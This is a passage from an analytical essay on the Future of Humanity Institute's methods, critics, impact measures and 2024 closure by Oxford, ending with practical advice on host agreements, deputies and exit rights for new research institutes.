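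If researchers don't do the administration, someone else has to. At FHI much of it fell on a few people, and Singh sometimes worked 22 hours a day. Bostrom has praised such efforts as heroic, but a founder should treat them as a sign that the institute has too few administrators or too many tasks.

### Advice for anyone starting another FHI

Sandberg's report ends with advice on replicating the institute. His top priorities are researching important topics, finding excellent people and giving them what they need. A new institute should tolerate eccentrics and protect them from bureaucracy without neglecting relations with its host. It should avoid rules about credentials and add structure as it grows. It should also work on subjects before they become fashionable and stay with them long enough to build a field.

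He quotes a member of FHI who warns that there is "no cookie-cutter template". The member argues that FHI depended on a few rare people and the way they thought together, and that protection from outside demands was useful only because those people were there. An administrator who copied the structure without them would be running a cargo cult, a term from stories of Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope that aircraft would bring them goods.

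The warning is plausible but hard to test. People identify "the right people" largely by who later succeeded, and FHI is a single case, so nobody can tell whether a given habit helped or hindered its work. The member is more optimistic about FHI's style of thinking, saying it has already spread to other groups, so a founder no longer has to create it from nothing. Sandberg suggests that anyone hoping to repeat FHI should first ask which important topics the new organisation would pursue.

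### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

An institute that hires people who fit its culture may end up with people who share its assumptions. Two researchers made this charge against the whole field from inside it, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk from the start. They describe it as a combination of three beliefs:

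- **Transhumanism**, the view that there is value in exploring enhanced or "posthuman" ways of living.
- **Total utilitarianism**, the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, which makes a future with vastly more happy people vastly better.
- **Strong longtermism**, the view that in some situations we may be obliged to choose whatever is best for the very long run.

As evidence of dominance, they report that Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them by May 2021, while a 2018 paper proposing an alternative had 24. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because the older papers had much longer to collect citations and some researchers who cited them may have disagreed with them.

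Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people hold these three beliefs. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men. Neither figure measures how many people worldwide would accept the three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be right, but they object to letting a small group with one outlook advise governments on risks that affect everyone. Most researchers in the field work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and depend on a few very rich donors, some of whom also advise the institutes.

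The assumptions affect what researchers count as a disaster. Under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress is an existential catastrophe, as is extinction in a nuclear war. The assumptions also affect which remedies researchers consider. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field dismisses bans on dangerous technology as unrealistic. The field prefers differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp reply that a 1976 treaty seems to have stopped research on weather weapons, and that nobody has explained why adjusting the pace of many technologies would be easier than banning a few.

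They worry most that research on existential risk could increase it. Governments often use a threat to justify emergency powers, and extinction is the greatest threat possible. In the United States, fear of sudden nuclear war led to a system in which the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" considers technologies that would destroy civilisation by default, and discusses preventing this through worldwide surveillance, possibly with cameras that everyone must wear.

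Cremer and Kemp want researchers to consider how likely a disaster is separately from how bad it would be. They also recommend stating moral assumptions openly, borrowing methods from climate science and disaster research, bringing in people with different values and backgrounds, and putting policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

In an argument that bears directly on hiring, they cite theoretical work and simulations in which a varied group solves problems more accurately than a uniform group whose members are individually better. Suppose, for example, that the right answer is 10. Two similar experts both say 13, so their average is wrong by 3. Two people from different fields say 5 and 15, so each is wrong by 5, but their average is exactly right. The benefit disappears if they err in the same direction, so an institute gains most from hiring people whose training leads them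 to make different mistakes.

An institute on the great filter could easily study why civilisations fail to expand without deciding whether they should.

### The replies, and what has changed

In a companion post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer describes the paper's reception before publication. More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published text was version 28. Some reviewers improved the arguments, but others, including senior scholars, tried to prevent publication because they feared the paper would offend donors. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified.

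Several grant-makers replied in the comments. One promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutes in any of his decisions. Another wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds said that it wanted to pay for critiques. These replies are evidence that the funders were more tolerant than the scholars had assumed. They do not fully solve the problem, because people can censor themselves even when no donor has threatened them.

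Other commenters criticised the paper itself, most often for covering too much and for often asserting claims instead of arguing for them. One reader noted that it ignored the usual defence of differential technological development and never explained how future generations could take part in democratic decisions. Another found it hard to reconcile a halt to dangerous research with suspicion of global governance, since rival countries were unlikely to stop without some authority to coordinate them.

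Readers also thought the paper unfair to Bostrom, who had presented the vulnerable world as a hypothesis and discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer answered that Bostrom's work should be judged by how readers are likely to use it. He had published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it to the public. Her reply justifies a warning about how people might use Bostrom's paper, but the critics were right that his argument was conditional.

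The commenters then disagreed about whether funders should stop supporting researchers who repeatedly argue badly. Some thought they obviously should, while others feared that funders would mistake disagreement for poor quality. A director risks the same mistake with every contract. An assessment from someone outside the institute who shares the researcher's doubts would help.

There is little sign that the criticism led to the reforms the critics wanted. The podcast Critiques of EA (2023) discussed more democratic and less centralised decision-making with Cremer, and listed a later forum post, "The EA community does not own its donors' money", that argued against some of her proposals. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?* expressed surprise that Cremer's recommendations had received so little public discussion. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) published their argument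 again as a book chapter, *Democratising Risk*, they still described the field as "currently dominated" by the same approach.

Some institutes and funders have nevertheless moved towards what the two authors recommended. MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, the kind of measure they said the field dismissed. GovAI adopted strict rules on conflicts of interest and refused donations from for-profit organisations, and Coefficient Giving has found more donors. The rapid progress of AI and the collapse of FTX explain these changes at least as well as the paper does. It is unclear whether any institute has submitted its recommendations to a citizens' assembly.

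### Papers, policy, people and organisations

Bostrom kept his own score of FHI's success on a whiteboard. It rose slowly over the years and fell after setbacks. He often worked at night, so he usually changed it when nobody else was there, and he told Ough that the method was "shrouded in mystery". Funders will want a measure that other people can check.

Papers are the easiest output to count. FHI produced 40 journal papers from November 2005 to July 2007, or about ten for each of its four researchers, and had another 32 in preparation. But its closing website lists only about sixty key papers from all nineteen years, which FHI would have matched in less than three years at its early pace. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

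Citations show that people noticed a paper, but not that they understood or agreed with it. Sandberg describes the estimate that automation threatened 47 per cent of jobs as both widely cited and misunderstood. Citations also miss the influence of ideas that have come into general use. Many people now use the term "information hazard", meaning true information that could do harm if it spread, without citing the institute that helped to develop the idea.

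Policymakers' use of research is closer to what an institute wants to achieve. At least eight FHI researchers spoke to the UK Parliament. Toby Ord advised the office of the UN Secretary-General, and the British prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* at the UN General Assembly. FHI also helped write *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably.

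Cremer and Kemp use some of the same events as evidence that an unrepresentative group is gaining power. They criticise *Future Proof* for supporting research on safer advanced AI without considering a delay. A count of speeches and quotations cannot settle this dispute, because it measures an institute's influence and not whether its advice was good. It also does not show what the government would have done without the advice.

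An institute's former staff may matter more than anything it publishes. Ough reports that people trained at FHI now work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Jan Leike, for example, later led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. But FHI chose people who were already promising, and some would have had similar careers anyway.

A training programme could test its own contribution by choosing among equally good candidates by lot. Suppose it has twenty such candidates for ten places, and five years later seven of those it accepted and four of those it rejected are doing important research. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the programme's favour almost one time in five, so a small institute would have to combine the results of several years before it learned much.

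Another possible measure is the organisations an institute helps to start, and FHI helped to start many. GovAI grew directly out of FHI, and FHI's administrator became CSER's first executive director. A group blog that FHI started in 2006 led to LessWrong. Sandberg and Peter Eckersley, a research associate, started the AI Objectives Institute. Sandberg says FHI was very successful at producing successors, though many of them have different aims. More than one group can also claim credit for the same organisation. CSER would probably have existed without FHI's administrator, since its three founders were already committed, but it might have taken longer to open.

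Totals also don't show how much depends on one person. Open Philanthropy had this concern about Bostrom's role when it assessed FHI in 2017. Most of the figures above come from Sandberg, who worked at FHI for almost all of its existence and warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete.

### Has the risk fallen?

None of these measures shows how much an institute has reduced existential risk. Checking whether a catastrophe has happened is almost useless as a test over an institute's lifetime. Suppose the risk is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, and an institute's work immediately halves it. The chance of getting through the next twenty years then rises from 96.4 to 98.3 per cent. Humanity would very probably survive in either case, so its survival would be very weak evidence that the institute had reduced the risk.

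Comparing estimates of the risk before and after an institute's work is also a poor way to judge its results, because the estimates differ too much. Cremer and Kemp list Ord's estimate of one in six beside Martin Rees's one in two, although Rees includes the collapse of civilisation. Lowering the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be very valuable, but nobody could detect the change among disagreements this large. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best method for estimating these risks, and concludes that researchers often apply a method poorly when better applications exist.

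A precise calculation can also be misleading. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full chance of a disaster is

P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake then adds one in 10 million to the risk, a hundred times the calculated figure. Ord and colleagues used the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. The same problem affects an institute that claims to have cut a risk by one in a million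 if there is a one in 100 chance that its reasoning is wrong.

Some supporters of this research avoid measurement by appealing to the size of the future. Cremer and Kemp quote a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵⁴ future people, so that cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10³² lives on average. Almost any institute that did slightly more good than harm would count as a great success by this standard, so it cannot help a donor choose between two institutes. Using it also means assuming that the work did more good than harm, which is uncertain even for Leike's widely used training method.

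A director can check whether the research was accurate and whether it changed anyone's decisions. Before a Mars mission returns its results, an institute on the great filter could publish its rules for revising the odds and the findings that its funders say would change their spending. Once the results were in, outsiders could see whether the institute had followed its rules and whether the funders had spent differently.

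## How institutes break down and close

The Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring in late 2020, and Oxford closed the institute more than three years later, on 16 April 2024. Former staff, the university and outside critics explain the closure differently. Some of their explanations involve events that came after the hiring freeze began, so those events cannot have caused the freeze, but they could have influenced the final decision.

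### Friction with the faculty

The friction began long before the freeze. Ough quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before he went to run CSER, as writing that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He was dividing his time between the two institutes by 2013, so the friction dates from the early 2010s or earlier.

Most of the offences were small. The university criticised staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges.

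FHI had its own complaints. Releasing one small grant took 308 emails, which led an administrator to coin "the Oxford" as a unit of work. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and charities, and hold conferences without taking every plan through the university. He thought the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them forty years later with someone who taught the same thing. Some people at FHI also thought delay mattered morally. Bostrom had argued in an earlier paper that the future could contain so much happiness that any delay in reaching it wastes an astronomical amount of value.

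FHI grew larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. Sandberg writes that the donation behind Open Philanthropy's 2018 award was the largest in the faculty's history. Several FHI researchers told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. Bostrom remembers new rules and procedures piling up, and now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

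### The freeze and the resignation letter

In late 2020 the faculty barred FHI from hiring and fundraising. Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed these measures were meant to throttle the institute.

Because FHI used short contracts, a complete freeze would have left it with no staff without any further decision. Suppose 40 people have three-year contracts ending at evenly spaced dates, 30 per cent of them get a three-year extension, and nobody leaves early.

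| Time since the freeze began | Staff remaining |
|---|---|
| Start | 40 |
| 1 year | 31 |
| 2 years | 21 |
| 3 years | 12 |

The actual freeze was less strict because the faculty occasionally relaxed it after negotiation, but some people also left before their contracts ended. By June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

FHI asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to tell the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. According to staff, Oxford reacted badly. The request may have looked like an attempt to use a donor's money to bypass the faculty.

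Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. He wrote a letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some of FHI's allies. In it he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and gave his own research priority over FHI's relationship with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom considered the letter well-meaning but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough he had hoped to help FHI improve.

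The faculty had already frozen hiring by then, so the letter cannot explain the freeze. It is still important evidence because it shows that, while FHI might still have been saved, a senior colleague who admired Bostrom partly blamed him for the breakdown.

Tanya Singh, who had kept much of the administration going, left in June 2022. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours. That summer, FHI staff were among many people travelling between Oxford and the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning large gifts to longtermist causes. His company, FTX, collapsed in November. Even if the gifts had arrived, they might not have helped FHI, which already had a large grant that it could not spend.

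### The 1996 email and Bostrom's suspension

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In the email, he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people, as an example of the blunt way of speaking he liked, and wrote out a racial slur to show how most people would hear the claim. Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist turned critic, had found the email, and Bostrom released it himself when he learned it was about to come out.

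He called the email "disgusting" and said he completely repudiated it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and healthcare sometimes leads to differences in cognitive ability, and that it was outside his expertise to say whether genes also contribute to differences between groups. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague called it insensitive. Torres and other critics cited both the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

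The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but by their account the university would discuss this only with Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the investigators did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

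### Failed rescue plans and the end

During these years FHI's senior staff discussed several ways to save it. Bostrom could direct the research while a chief executive ran everything else. FHI could join one of Oxford's colleges, which are separate from its faculties. It could move to the Faculty of Physics, and talks about this did begin. It could also leave the university, as GovAI had done.

None of these plans succeeded. Staff valued their connection with Oxford and were reluctant to leave. They suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but no public evidence supports this.

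In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who asked for his computer back. Bostrom, who was working on a book in the Alps, had expected the faculty to let FHI "bleed out" and said that the closure came as a relief. At a farewell gathering in a pub, Toby Ord called FHI's death "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

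### Testing the explanations against the dates

Oxford has said very little in public about closing FHI. A spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. The university told Ough only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. Bostrom reports that the university said it did not have the operational capacity to manage FHI.

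Lack of capacity is a plausible reason for the 2020 freeze. A philosophy faculty was trying to process appointments for a multidisciplinary institute of about 40 people that still had a record grant to spend. It is a weaker reason for closing FHI in 2024, when the institute was much smaller and should have needed less help. But by then the faculty may have been considering the effort of repairing a bad relationship as well as the paperwork.

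In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Cherwell reports that Bostrom also described a "pressure to conform". The new rules and the freeze came before either scandal, which supports the staff's view that the relationship with the faculty was the central problem. The timing doesn't establish a motive, though. A two-month delay in processing a form could come from hostility or overwork, and almost all the published detail comes from FHI's side.

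The COVID-19 pandemic does not seem enough to explain the timing. Many universities paused hiring in 2020, but such a pause would not normally have stopped fundraising too, or lasted for years.

After the closure, Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that Oxford's administration was poor and had sometimes behaved very badly, but he thought this was roughly what anyone should expect from a very old institution with more than 10,000 employees. Bostrom had chosen to base FHI at Oxford and had benefited from its reputation, so in Ó hÉigeartaigh's opinion he should have learned to work within the university's limits or moved the institute elsewhere.

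Oliver Habryka, who proposed a Berkeley-based successor to FHI, defended Bostrom. He argued that institutes in similar positions had given in to outside pressure and lost their originality, so FHI may not have been able to stay independent without its conflicts. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that many of the disputes had little to do with intellectual independence.

The details suggest that each of them was right about some of the disputes. FHI could have cancelled a SIM card or filled in a risk assessment without changing its research, but hiring only people with conventional philosophical careers would have changed the research a great deal. Sandberg concedes much of Ó hÉigeartaigh's case. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics and sociality", and that it made several serious mistakes because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages.

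Other critics point to FHI's ideas and associates. The Center for Genetics and Society has criticised Bostrom since at least 2006 for supporting genetic enhancement. In *End of the Future of Humanity*, published in Biopolitical Times, it guessed that Bankman-Fried's disgrace might have affected Oxford's attitude. Torres called FHI's work "eugenics on steroids". Elon Musk gave FHI £1 million for AI research in 2015, and Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later became a hazard to the institute's reputation.

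The scandals cannot have caused the freeze, which began about two years before FTX collapsed. Bostrom published the email two months after the collapse. The older objections to transhumanism don't explain the timing either, because Oxford had hosted FHI's work on human enhancement since 2006. The scandals could still have influenced the decision not to renew contracts, which came a few months after the investigation ended. Bostrom asked the university whether the email had played a part, and he says the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him, though a university might be reluctant to admit such a reason.

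FHI most likely closed because its host was too small and the institute neglected that host. The faculty may also have been hostile, but nobody outside it can tell how much this mattered. The scandals left FHI with fewer allies and without its director for seven months, when it most needed someone to negotiate.

### The Global Priorities Institute and its London relative

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) had the same host. When it opened in 2018, Oxford placed it in the Faculty of Philosophy and planned for it to work closely with the Department of Economics, according to the university's *new global priorities institute opens*. Its founding director was the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. The economist Eva Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves.

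For several years GPI's success suggested that FHI had caused many of its own problems. A former FHI employee recalled that GPI kept hiring while FHI could not, which would mean that the freeze did not apply to the whole faculty. But the faculty could also understand and judge GPI's work much more easily. GPI's staff published in well-known philosophy and economics journals, and its training programme for future economists sent people on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. Ough calls GPI "less zany" and "more academically legible" than FHI.

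The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). GPI gave no reason in its closing statement, and there seems to be no other public explanation. It may have lost funding, staff or the faculty's support. Finishing its work was probably not the reason, since it told readers that many areas in its research agendas still had "substantial room for further research".

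Two closures in the same faculty within sixteen months look suspicious, but it is hard to conclude much about the faculty without knowing the reason for the second. The closures show that an institute can close even when it fits in with its host.

In 2026 the London School of Economics announced a Global Priorities Research Group. According to LSE, the group will do philosophical research on ethical prioritisation, to help people and institutions decide how to use scarce resources. This is close to the philosophical part of GPI's mission, but LSE's short description does not mention economics or psychology, in which GPI also had programmes.

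It is unclear whether the group has any formal connection with GPI, but the two work on the same subject and share a network of researchers. LSE will host a workshop on global priorities research in December 2026, and PhilEvents' *1st London Workshop on Global Priorities Research* lists eight speakers so far. Two of them, Greaves and Christian Tarsney, worked at GPI, and at least three others have written papers with its researchers. The London group is therefore better described as related to GPI than as a continuation of it.

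### An institute that changed its mission

MIRI has survived several changes of purpose, including its 2024 shift from technical research to policy and communications. Because it is an independent charity, it did not need a host institution's approval for that shift.

MIRI's donors were still free to disagree. The $3.4 million it raised in its late 2025 fundraiser would have covered only about five months of its planned spending for 2026. An institute with no reserves might have had to make cuts before the larger gifts arrived. FHI had plenty of money but no permission to spend it. Reserves protect an institute when its donors have doubts, but they help little when its host controls the account.

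Sometimes an institute is right to close. Sandberg is sorry that FHI closed and thinks it could have achieved far more, but he takes some comfort that it did not outlive its purpose. Organisations can drift from their purpose and go on using money and people that others could use better. An institute on the great filter might reach that point if its models stopped producing new results and no telescope or Mars mission was due for twenty years.

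### Warning signs

The signs in the table come mainly from FHI, the only closure in this field with a detailed public history.

| Warning sign | What happened at FHI | A possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Simple transactions take longer and longer | One small grant needed 308 emails | Record how long each payment and appointment takes, and review the figures with the host every term |
| The institute outgrows its host | FHI became larger than the body that housed it | Agree on extra administrators before accepting a large grant |
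| The host gets a new head | Staff say relations worsened after 2018 | Put informal arrangements in writing before the old head leaves |
| A donor has to plead for the institute | Open Philanthropy approached the vice-chancellor | Ask someone whom both sides trust to mediate |
| A senior colleague resigns over management | Cotton-Barratt left in August 2021 | Have a board member investigate and reply within a month |
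| One person holds the administration together | Singh left, and a part-timer replaced her | Split the job between two people while she is still there |
| Only the director can speak for the institute | Staff could get no answers in 2023 | Name a deputy whom the host accepts |

The first three signs were visible before the freeze, when FHI had about 40 staff and could have left with most of them. The others appeared or caused harm later, when FHI had fewer good options.

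None of these signs proves that an institute is about to fail. Many university researchers complain about paperwork, and heads of department change every few years. Ominous events are easy to pick out in hindsight, and there is no comparable record of institutes that had the same problems and recovered. A director might reasonably ignore one sign, but three or four in the same year would justify talking to a lawyer and the main funder.

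### Terms that the host has to keep

Written terms for appointments, notice and leaving may not protect an institute if they appear only in a letter from the dean. A research group inside a university is usually not a separate legal body, so it cannot sue its host. If the host breaks its promises, the director can only appeal to a more senior official.

The funder is in a stronger position because it makes its own agreement with the university. It could pay the grant in instalments, each conditional on the host processing appointments within, say, twelve weeks, and keep the right to move unspent money to another organisation. Such terms might have saved part of FHI's 2018 award. A university may refuse them, but a founder is better off learning this before the institute moves in. Agreeing on terms at the start is also less provocative than sending a donor to the vice-chancellor after relations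 have broken down.

### A deputy who runs operations

FHI's senior staff eventually considered appointing a chief executive. A new institute could have a deputy from the first day, with authority to sign for spending, manage staff and represent the institute if the director is ill or suspended. In the earlier three-year budget, replacing the administrator on £35,000 with a deputy on £65,000 would add £48,000 a year, including employer's contributions and university overheads of 25 per cent. Over three years that is £144,000, or 8 per cent of the £1.8 million budget.

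The deputy's most valuable work may be outside the institute. Sandberg advises finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders" who understand both the institute and its host. A deputy who has worked in the faculty's administration would know which rules the faculty cares about and which it quietly ignores. The deputy could also volunteer for some of the dull committee work that FHI's researchers avoided, so that the faculty gets something in return.

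Appointing a deputy will not help if the director overrules them whenever a deadline clashes with research. The board should list in writing which decisions are the deputy's to make. It should also ask the host once a year, without the director present, how the relationship is going.

### A right to leave while there is still a team

A right to leave loses value quickly during a hiring freeze. In the example above, the institute still has about 35 of its 40 people after six months, but only 21 after two years. The agreement could therefore allow the institute to leave with its grants if the host blocks appointments for more than six months. Staff would have to agree to join the new employer, and those from abroad may also need new visas.

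The founder can prepare by registering a small charity at the start, with trustees and a bank account, and keeping it almost dormant. Otherwise the institute may need another charity to sponsor it while it sets up its own, as GovAI did. The charity should hold the institute's reserve, which in the earlier example was £300,000, or six months of spending. FHI also had a large reserve, but Oxford held the money, so the reserve gave FHI no independence from the university.

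People may still refuse to go. Those at FHI wanted to keep their connection with Oxford, and a researcher with a child at a local school or a half-finished doctorate has more to lose than a director. The founder should ask recruits early whether they would move and what would persuade them. If most would stay with the university whatever happened, the right to leave is of little use, and the founder should put more effort into getting on with the host.

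The charity should also own the institute's web address and keep copies of its papers and mailing list. This costs a few pounds a year and would have let FHI keep control of its website.
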